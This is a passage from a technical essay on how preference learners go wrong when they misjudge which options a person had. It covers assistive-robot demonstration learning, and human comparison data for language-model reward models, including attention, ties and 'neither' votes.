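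Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) call this problem choice set confounding. It can mislead even a learner that knows exactly which options each person had. Suppose half the users of a film service rank horror first, comedy second and documentaries third, while the other half rank comedy first, documentaries second and horror third. The service has a good idea of which group each user is in, so it offers horror and comedy to the first group, and comedy and documentaries to the second.

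Each user picks their favourite of the two genres on offer. Those offered horror and comedy always choose horror, and those offered comedy and documentaries always choose comedy. A learner that fits one reward function to all users concludes that people like horror best, and recommends it to people who like it least. The learner knew each person's choice set but overlooked that the set itself was evidence of the person's taste.

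Methods from causal inference can help if the service sometimes makes a different offer. Suppose it offers horror and comedy to horror fans 90 percent of the time and to the others 10 percent of the time. Horror wins 90 percent of these comparisons. If the learner divides each choice by the probability that this kind of user gets this offer, the two groups count equally and horror wins 50 percent. To do this, the learner must know something about the users that predicts which offers they get. If the service never offers horror to the second group, the learner can't find out what they think of it by weighting choices.

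The approach of Barseghyan and colleagues allows for this dependence, but the dependence widens the range of taste distributions consistent with the data. They simulated households choosing among 101 deductibles. The range was wider when cautious households considered only the safer deductibles and the rest only the riskier ones than when the sets were random. Cautious households never considered very high deductibles, so they couldn't switch to one when prices rose, and price changes revealed less about their preferences. The dependence widened the range more when households considered 30 deductibles than when they considered 70.

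Similarly, a robot arm user who cares about not spilling her coffee may practise with the joystick until she can keep the cup level, so users' skill would be correlated with their preferences.

### From shoppers to robots

Economists and robot designers use closely related mathematics. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare economists' models of sequences of choices with inverse reinforcement learning, the machine-learning name for inferring a reward from behaviour. Under common assumptions, both lead to the Boltzmann formula. In both, each situation has a set of feasible actions. Economists often explain apparent randomness in behaviour by supposing that the person knows something the researcher doesn't.

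The methods also work at large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its suggested routes by 16 to 24 percent. Some of those drivers surely didn't know every road, so an inferred reward can be useful even if the assumed options are imperfect.

But an assistive robot may see only a handful of demonstrations from one person, far too few for the cereal method. It could assume that her options are the things she has already done and wait for her to show it more. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that this could take a very long time. A person teaching a task tries to do it well, so she rarely demonstrates her worst options, which the robot most needs to see because they show how much worse she could have done.

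If she has $n$ options with rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability that her worst option appears at least once in $N$ demonstrations is at most

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-2+e^{\beta}}{n-1+e^{\beta}}\right)^{N}$$

In their example, she can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, and β is 5. The chance that she turns it over in any one demonstration is 1 in 149. The chance that the robot has seen it happen is only 29 percent after 50 demonstrations, and takes 104 demonstrations to reach 50 percent.

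### Inventing worse demonstrations

Jonnavittula and Losey have the robot generate the missing options. It starts with the user's demonstrations and adds altered versions of each one, which she could probably have produced with less care or effort. It then applies Bayes' rule in the usual way, as if these were all the options she had.

They suggest three kinds of alteration. The first adds noise to the path, as though she had nudged the joystick the wrong way. The second looks for a path close to hers that needs less input. If $\xi$ is her path, $U$ is a sequence of joystick inputs and $g(U)$ is the path these inputs produce, the robot finds

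$$U^* = \arg\min_U \; \lVert \xi - g(U)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert U\rVert_1^2$$

The first term keeps the new path close to hers, and the second penalises the total amount of input. The third kind of alteration replaces the second term with a penalty on changes from one input to the next, so the robot finds a path she could have made by holding the joystick fairly steady:

$$U^* = \arg\min_U \; \lVert \xi - g(U)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_t \lVert u^t - u^{t-1}\rVert^2$$

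The clumsy user, for example, spills three quarters of her coffee. If the generated versions spill the whole cup, the robot assumes her options were to spill ¾ or all of it. It then assigns a probability of 0.78 to her wanting the cup upright, the same as it would with her true options. A robot that assumes she could have done anything would assign 0.08.

The number $\lambda$ has to be about right. If it is close to zero, the altered paths are nearly identical to hers and the robot learns almost nothing from the comparison. If it is very large, the penalty on input means the robot arm hardly moves in the altered paths, and any purposeful movement will look like a strong preference. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that the right setting may depend on the task.

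### Four simulations and ten students

They compared their method with one that assumed the user could have given any demonstration and one that generated only the noisy versions. The simulations also included the ideal learner from their proofs.

The simulations used the lava world, the lunar lander, the three race cars and a game in which the user balances a pole on a moving cart but can't change her input often. In each, the learner chose among a short list of possible rewards that the researchers had written. Jonnavittula and Losey report that, at different levels of β, their method inferred what the simulated people wanted despite the flawed demonstrations.

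The ten students who taught the real arm had a joystick with two directions of movement, while the arm had seven joints. The first task was to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle. The arm needed to rotate to get around the obstacle, but the students could control only the position of its hand. The second task was to stack a marker while the researchers added noise to the arm's motion. The third was to carry coffee, but moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup.

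Each student gave three to five demonstrations per task, and all three methods learned from them. The researchers measured the error in the learned reward weights and the robot's regret against the best possible path. The learner that assumed any demonstration was possible copied the students' mistakes. The full method produced nearly the best possible paths, with lower error and regret than the version with only noisy alternatives. In a survey, the students also rated the full method significantly higher than the other two on questions such as whether the robot had learned their goal and whether they trusted it.

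Both of these learners assume small sets, so the comparison with noise alone suggests that a small set isn't enough unless its options are relevant. If the task is to rotate the arm around an obstacle, slightly shaky versions of the same path may all rotate about equally, so a learner comparing them would learn little about whether rotation matters.

However, the researchers chose all three tasks so that the students would struggle to show what they wanted. The study therefore doesn't show whether the method would also work well for people who can do exactly what they intend. It was also small, and the participants were students rather than the people with disabilities for whom the researchers developed the method.

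### When the invented options are wrong

The robot may generate an option that the user couldn't have produced, or one that is better than her demonstration. The experiments didn't test either case separately, but the coffee example shows what could happen. Each row describes a user who spills three quarters of the cup:

| What she wants | Could spill | Options the robot generates, plus her own | Correct belief in "upright" | Robot's belief |
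|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | ¾, 1 | ¾, 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Spilled | ½, ¾ | ¾, 1 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Upright | ¾, 1 | ½, ¾ | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Upright | ¾, 1 | ½, ¾, 1 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the coffee is stale and she wants to pour it all out, but she can pour out only three quarters. The robot generates a path that empties the cup and treats it as a sloppy version of her movement that she avoided, so it infers that she was trying to keep the coffee in.

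In the third row, the generated path spills less than hers. This could easily happen if she spills coffee by overcorrecting, since steadier use of the joystick would spill less. The robot then assumes she turned down the better path. The last row shows that adding a worse path as well reduces the harm from this assumption but doesn't eliminate it.

A path that needs little input isn't necessarily easy, either. The robot finds it by searching over sequences of inputs, and the best sequence may be two short nudges at exactly the right moments. She might be as unable to time those nudges as she is to keep the cup level.

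The generated options also depend on her demonstration, so McFadden's guarantee for subsets doesn't apply. The method works to the extent that people's demonstrations are better, by their own standards, than sloppier versions. That is plausible for someone trying hard to teach a robot, but less so for someone the robot happens to observe.

### Asking the person

Jonnavittula and Losey deliberately avoid asking the user for anything beyond her demonstrations, but asking for more would often be simpler. Barseghyan and colleagues list economics studies that surveyed people about which coffee brands or banks they had heard of, and others that used records of web browsing or vending machine stock. They recommend collecting more data of this kind.

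A robot can ask a user to show the limits of what she can do. She could first carry the cup as level as possible, and then tip out as much as possible. The robot knows the goal each time, so it doesn't have to infer one. If she spills three quarters on the first attempt and everything on the second, the robot has learned the range of her options from two demonstrations. It would probably have needed more than a hundred if it had just waited. She may do better with practice, so the robot would need to check again later.

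If the robot only needs to know what to do with this cup of coffee, it should ask whether she wants the cup upright. Learning about her options is more useful in the long run, because the same limits will affect her other demonstrations with the joystick.

Asking what someone noticed is harder. If a researcher asks the peanut shopper whether she considered the plain pack, the shopper learns that it exists, which changes her options on the next trip. She may also say yes because it seems the sensible answer. Asking which packs she looked at doesn't reveal the plain pack, but it relies on her memory.

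### Keeping several sets in play

A learner that can't find out the true set can give each possible set a probability, as it already does with rewards. If her options stay the same throughout, the probability of a series of choices is

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_N \mid r) = \sum_{C} P(C \mid r) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(c_i \mid r, C)$$

The term $P(C \mid r)$ allows for people with different tastes having different options. Suppose the robot thinks the coffee user is equally likely to be clumsy, with only ¾ and 1 available, or skilled, with all five amounts available. It starts with no idea whether she wants the cup upright, and her skill doesn't depend on what she wants. She then spills three quarters every time:

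| Demonstrations | Belief in "upright" if the robot assumes she is skilled | If it is unsure | If it knows she is clumsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 5 | Below 0.001 | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |

The robot that is unsure of her options soon does as well as the one that knows them. A skilled user who wanted the cup upright would hardly ever spill exactly three quarters, and one who wanted it spilled would usually empty it. The demonstrations are therefore evidence that she is clumsy, and the robot interprets them as those of a clumsy user.

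The same approach prevents a serious error with the peanut shopper. After five purchases, the learner that assumed she saw both packs put the probability that she liked flashy packaging at 99 percent. If the learner starts with a 50 percent probability that she sees only the flashy pack, its estimate rises to 59 percent after two purchases, then falls to 55 percent after five and 51 percent after ten. It falls because the longer she buys only the flashy pack, the more likely it becomes that she never sees the other one.

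This works because the learner thinks her preference is mild, and so expects her to sometimes buy the plain pack when she sees both. If her favourite pack, whichever it is, were worth 5 more to her than the other, she would almost always buy it when she saw both. Then, if the learner starts with a 50 percent chance that she sees only the flashy pack, five flashy purchases bring its belief that she likes flashy packs to 0.66. If it starts with a 10 percent chance, the belief reaches 0.91. The difference comes entirely from the learner's initial assumption about her attention.

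Listing every set is also impossible when there are many options. Ten options can form 1,023 sets, and Aguiar and Kashaev's method takes about six hours with ten brands, compared with less than a minute with five. A robot arm has far more than ten possible paths, so its designer would have to choose a few plausible sets, such as one for each level of skill, and the true set might not be among them.

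## Does showing people the options remove the error?

A designer can show a person the options instead of inferring them. Developers of language models do this when they show someone two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a reward model, a learner that scores each answer.

The argument that this removes the error is short. The developer knows which two answers were on offer, so nobody has to guess the options. With β at 1, the Boltzmann formula becomes the logistic curve

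$$P(A) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

But the true choice set includes only the options the person considered, and displaying an answer doesn't guarantee that she read it. The argument also requires that she judged the answers on the same qualities the learner will use to explain her choice, and that one of the buttons matched what she wanted to say.

### Did she read both answers?

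Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams to estimate where 59 online workers looked while judging chatbot answers. About half of the tasks showed two answers side by side. People looked mostly at the early part of an answer, especially if it was long. Reading styles varied widely, and some people barely read the answer. Careless reading may be more common than it was in this sample, because the researchers had already removed 24 workers for looking at too little of the text and writing weak summaries.

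The further people read into the right-hand answer, the more likely they were to prefer it. Chang and colleagues think this is because people finish answers they like, but people may also be unable to give an answer credit for passages they didn't read. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory study of 24 people, also found that people read the answers they preferred differently from the ones they didn't.

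The harm from skipping answers depends on which ones people skip. Suppose one answer's reward is higher by 1, so that 73 percent of people who read both prefer it. On a fifth of trials, people read only one answer and pick that one. If they are equally likely to read either one, the better answer's share of picks falls to 68 percent. The learner then estimates the difference in reward as 0.78 instead of 1, but still ranks the two answers correctly.

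If the better answer is long and, whenever people skip an answer, they skip that one, its share falls to 58 percent. It loses its majority once they skip it on about 32 percent of trials, the same threshold as for the shopper who overlooks the plain peanuts. Randomly swapping the left and right positions protects against people who read only the left-hand answer, but not against people who avoid long answers.

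### Close answers and hidden differences

People can also read both answers and miss what matters. Xing models this by letting attention vary from one comparison to the next. For a comparison $z$, the log odds of choosing the first answer are

$$\ell_z = \eta_z + \beta_z \Delta_z$$

Here $\Delta_z$ is the difference in reward that the person would find if she took everything relevant into account. Attention, $\beta_z$, multiplies this difference, so it acts like the rationality parameter but has a separate value for each pair. The default, $\eta_z$, is a bias towards one answer that doesn't depend on the difference in reward, such as a habit of picking the first one.

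Xing treats the formula as a simplification motivated by the economic theory of rational inattention, and doesn't claim to derive it in full. In that theory, people gather information only as long as it seems worth the effort. $\beta_z$ is 1 divided by the effort of gathering information, so people pay little attention to flaws that take a lot of work to check.

A comparison can be hard because the answers are about equally good, or because the difference between them is hard to see. For example, suppose two people ask a chatbot about the dose of a medicine, and each question gets two answers:

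| The two answers | True difference | Attention | Share choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the right dose, and one is slightly clearer | 0.1 | 1 | 52% |
| One gives a dangerous dose, and few people check | 4 | 0.025 | 52% |

The standard method infers a tiny difference in both cases. Collecting more votes doesn't help distinguish the cases, because the votes depend only on the product of attention and difference, which is 0.1 in both rows.

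Even finding out which answer is better takes many votes. If there is no default and the learner knows the level of attention, Xing proves that limiting the chance of error to $\alpha$ requires at least

$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta_z^2\,\Delta_z^2}$$

votes. With $\alpha$ at 5 percent, that is about 325 votes for either row of the table. Halving the attention quadruples the number, and at zero attention no number is enough.

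This affects programs that choose which pairs people label. In the standard model, a vote is most informative about the difference in reward when the two answers are almost equally popular. In Xing's model, the information in a vote also scales with the square of attention. A program that looks for evenly split votes may therefore waste labels on pairs where almost nobody can see the difference.

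Defaults can be even harder to detect. If people lean towards concise answers by a consistent amount, the learner can fit their votes perfectly by adding that amount to the reward of concise answers. Nothing in the votes then shows that the lean wasn't part of what people valued.

### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Xing gives an example in which uneven attention reverses a ranking. Three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. People compare B with C much more attentively than they compare either with A. We can imagine that A is a long, careful answer that people skim, while B and C are short and C contains an obvious mistake.

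Xing gives the attention values up to a common scale. At one scale for which the reversal holds, the numbers are:

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Votes for the better answer | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The standard method gives each answer a single score, so the gap between A and C has to equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. In the votes, the first gap is 0.4 and the other two add up to 2.4. No scores can match all three, so the method compromises. If each pair appears equally often and C's score is set to 0, the compromise is close to the scores that minimise

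$$(r_A - r_B - 0.4)^2 + (r_A - 0.4)^2 + (r_B - 2.0)^2$$

This gives 1.07 for A and 1.33 for B. The exact fit gives 0.98 and 1.11. B ranks first both times, although A is the best answer and 60 percent of people prefer it to B.

The ranking also depends on how often people see each pair. If A and B appeared together one and a half times as often as each of the other pairs, A would narrowly come first. The ranking goes wrong because attention is uneven across the pairs. If attention were equally low for all three, the scores would all shrink by the same factor and the order would be right.

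### Chatbot votes and tilted bars

Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous language models a question and vote for the better answer. The dataset has 57,477 votes on 64 models. Removing ties (31 percent of votes) and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models.

No set of scores could fit 4.2 percent of the total squared size of the log odds. Random noise would produce 2.5 percent on average and would reach 4.2 percent less than 1 percent of the time. The inconsistency is therefore probably real, but it is small. The best-fitting scores lose about 0.0034 bits per vote, and noise may account for more than half of that.

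Pooling votes from different people asking different questions can also create this pattern, even without uneven attention. The evidence was also weaker when Xing counted each tie as half a win for each model, because the chance of noise alone producing such a result rose to 6 percent.

A second dataset measures attention more directly. In it, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference is known. People varied sixfold in how strongly their choices responded to that difference.

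People took an average of 2.2 seconds to choose when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice gave 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better but almost none about the size of the difference, while response time gave 0.035 bits about the size. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, about the same as one step of real difference. However, people may look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it.

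Xing suggests that companies record response times to help separate close answers from hidden differences. The bar experiment doesn't test this, because its large differences were easy to see. Someone who doesn't notice a dangerous dose may take as long as someone weighing two equally good answers, or may decide quickly because nothing seems wrong.

### An unread answer or a missed flaw

Only some of these problems are choice set errors. If a person never read answer B, it is very close to an option she never considered, so the learner's two-option set is too large, as it was for the peanut shopper. If she read B but overlooked the dangerous dose, B was in her set and she misperceived it, like the man who took a street he wrongly thought led to the nearer doughnut shop.

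It may not be possible to tell from votes alone whether she missed one of the answers or read both without noticing the wrong dose. Making her scroll through both answers before voting helps with the first problem. It does little for the second, which requires someone to check the dose and point out the mistake.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. On four trials each, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as their choice. They failed to notice 91 percent of these swaps. This suggests that people have a poor understanding of what they chose and why, which is a problem for anyone who relies on their judgments. But they may have read both answers before choosing, so the result isn't evidence that a learner would be wrong about the options they had.

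A learner that knows both options can also be wrong about which quality made a person choose one of them. If people choose the better-researched answer and it is usually longer, the learner may conclude that they like length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that models trained to predict preferences favoured structured answers 89.5 percent of the time and wordier ones 60.1 percent of the time, and looks for the source of these biases in the training data.

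### When the answers are equally good

The buttons restrict what people can express. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) left out an "equally good" button when collecting human judgments for Nvidia's dataset, to discourage people from avoiding a choice and make them look harder for small differences. But if the answers are equal, $\Delta_z$ is zero and only the default is left in Xing's formula. A forced vote then records habits such as favouring the longer answer.

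The same team dropped the 22 percent of samples whose ratings averaged about zero because it regarded them as unreliable. Some of these pairs may have been genuine ties, which can be useful. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, study learners that rely on surface features such as length because these tend to accompany better answers in the training data. Adding pairs of equally good answers with different surface features reduces this problem, since the learner has to stop favouring one of them. Adding more data of the same kind doesn't remove it.

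Moya and colleagues made these ties by changing the style of an answer while keeping its substance. The model learns nothing from a tie if it already scores both answers equally, so they selected the ties they expected to have the most effect. They got similar improvements with fewer ties than when they picked ties at random. Ties from real annotators would be messier, because people may press "tie" when they have missed a difference.

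A tie can also mean something different from what the learner assumes. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined three sets of chatbot votes in which 30 to 40 percent were draws. Rating systems usually treat a draw as a sign that the two models are equally capable. But draws were hardly more common between models with similar ratings, and they were 37 percent more likely on very easy questions. Two models can both name the capital of France even if one is better overall. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions by 0.5 to 3 percent, depending on the rating system.

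Whether it is safe to discard ties depends on how people decide to declare one. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts two older statistical models to language-model training. In the Rao–Kupper model, people need a clear difference before they name a winner, and a margin $a$ sets how clear:

$$P(A) = \sigma(\Delta - a), \qquad P(B) = \sigma(-\Delta - a), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A) - P(B)$$

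If $\Delta$ and $a$ are both 1, A gets 50 percent of votes, B gets 12 percent, and the rest are ties. Discarding the ties leaves A with 81 percent of the votes, so the learner infers a difference of 1.43 instead of 1. In the Davidson model, ties don't change the ratio of wins, so discarding them doesn't cause this error. Finding out which model fits annotators better requires data from people who were allowed to declare ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) had no such data and described it as expensive to collect.

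### When both answers are bad

Annotators for the Nvidia dataset could press a button for "Neither response is valid", but the researchers excluded those votes. For a later dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*) removed any comparison if even one of its three to five annotators had pressed that button, so the reward model never learns from those votes.

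McFadden's result implies that dropping only the individual "neither" votes wouldn't bias the estimated differences in reward if people follow the Boltzmann formula. But the learner would lose information about whether either answer was any good.

Without a "neither" button, the learner makes a choice set error only if it treats the choice as an endorsement. Suppose the learner has two equally likely hypotheses. Either A and B are both good, with rewards of 2 and 1, or both are poor, with rewards of −2 and −3. Rejecting both is worth 0.

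| Options the learner assumes | Her choice | Belief that both answers are good |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | 0.50 |
| A, B, neither | A | 0.85 |
| A, B, neither | Neither | 0.10 |

If she had only two buttons, the first row is correct, and a learner that gets 0.85 has assumed an option she didn't have. If she also had the third button, the other two rows are correct, and they show how much the learner can infer from it.

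Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, use such a button to give the reward scale a meaningful zero. They define an answer's reward as

$$R(y) = \ln P(y) - \ln P(\text{neither})$$

so an answer with a positive reward is acceptable. This is useful when a system generates many answers and shows the user the one with the highest score, which may be only the least bad.

They tested the idea on 1,000 film-review prompts. When the system generated one answer per prompt, the reward model passed 104 unacceptable answers as acceptable. That number rose to 210 when the system picked the best of 32 answers. Generating answers in two batches and requiring a higher score reduced it to 63, with little loss in average quality. However, a sentiment classifier with added noise stood in for the annotators, so the experiment doesn't show how real people would use the button.

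*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a human audit in which the possible responses are A, B, "Tie", and "Both bad / cannot judge". The last response combines knowing that both answers are wrong, which is useful information about the answers, with being unable to judge, which only reflects the person's own limits. A separate "cannot judge" button could identify some of Xing's hidden differences, but only when people realise they might be missing something.

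### What a forced choice teaches

A good reply to the worry about forced choices is that a comparison is meant to measure only relative quality. Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change the probability of either choice. Comparisons therefore identify only differences in reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes. When someone picks the better of two bad answers, a learner that infers only that this answer is better than the other has made no mistake.

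Experiments on language models support this reply. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained language models on pairs of answers written by weaker models. They compared imitating the better answer in each pair with preference tuning, which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

| Model | Average score before training | After imitating the better answers | After preference tuning |
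|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitation made the models worse because they copied poor answers, while preference tuning made them slightly better. In a related experiment, the 8B model improved when the researchers trained it to prefer its own answers to a weaker model's, and got worse when they reversed the preferences.

Evidence from pairs of wrong answers is harder to interpret. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024) proposed training models to prefer less wrong answers when no right ones are available. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), Lee, Zhou and colleagues found that training on pairs of incorrect solutions raised a model's maths score from about 71.1 to 71.9 percent. Training it to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones raised the score to 73.0, but the score also rose when they trained it to prefer the incorrect ones. The gain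 from two wrong answers therefore doesn't prove that the model learned which was less wrong. None of these experiments tested people who wanted to reject both answers but had to pick one.

Even a correct comparison doesn't show how much of a feature the person wants. Geng and colleagues took a model that used about six bold headings per answer and trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. Afterwards it used 81 on average, making nearly every word a heading. When both answers in each pair had three headings, training barely changed the number. A person who prefers three headings to two probably doesn't want 81, but those pairs don't show an upper limit.

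A developer can supply some of this missing information without adding a button by sometimes offering "I don't know" as one of the two answers. If people prefer it to a confident answer about a medicine, the learner can infer that "I don't know" would have been the better answer for the chatbot to give.
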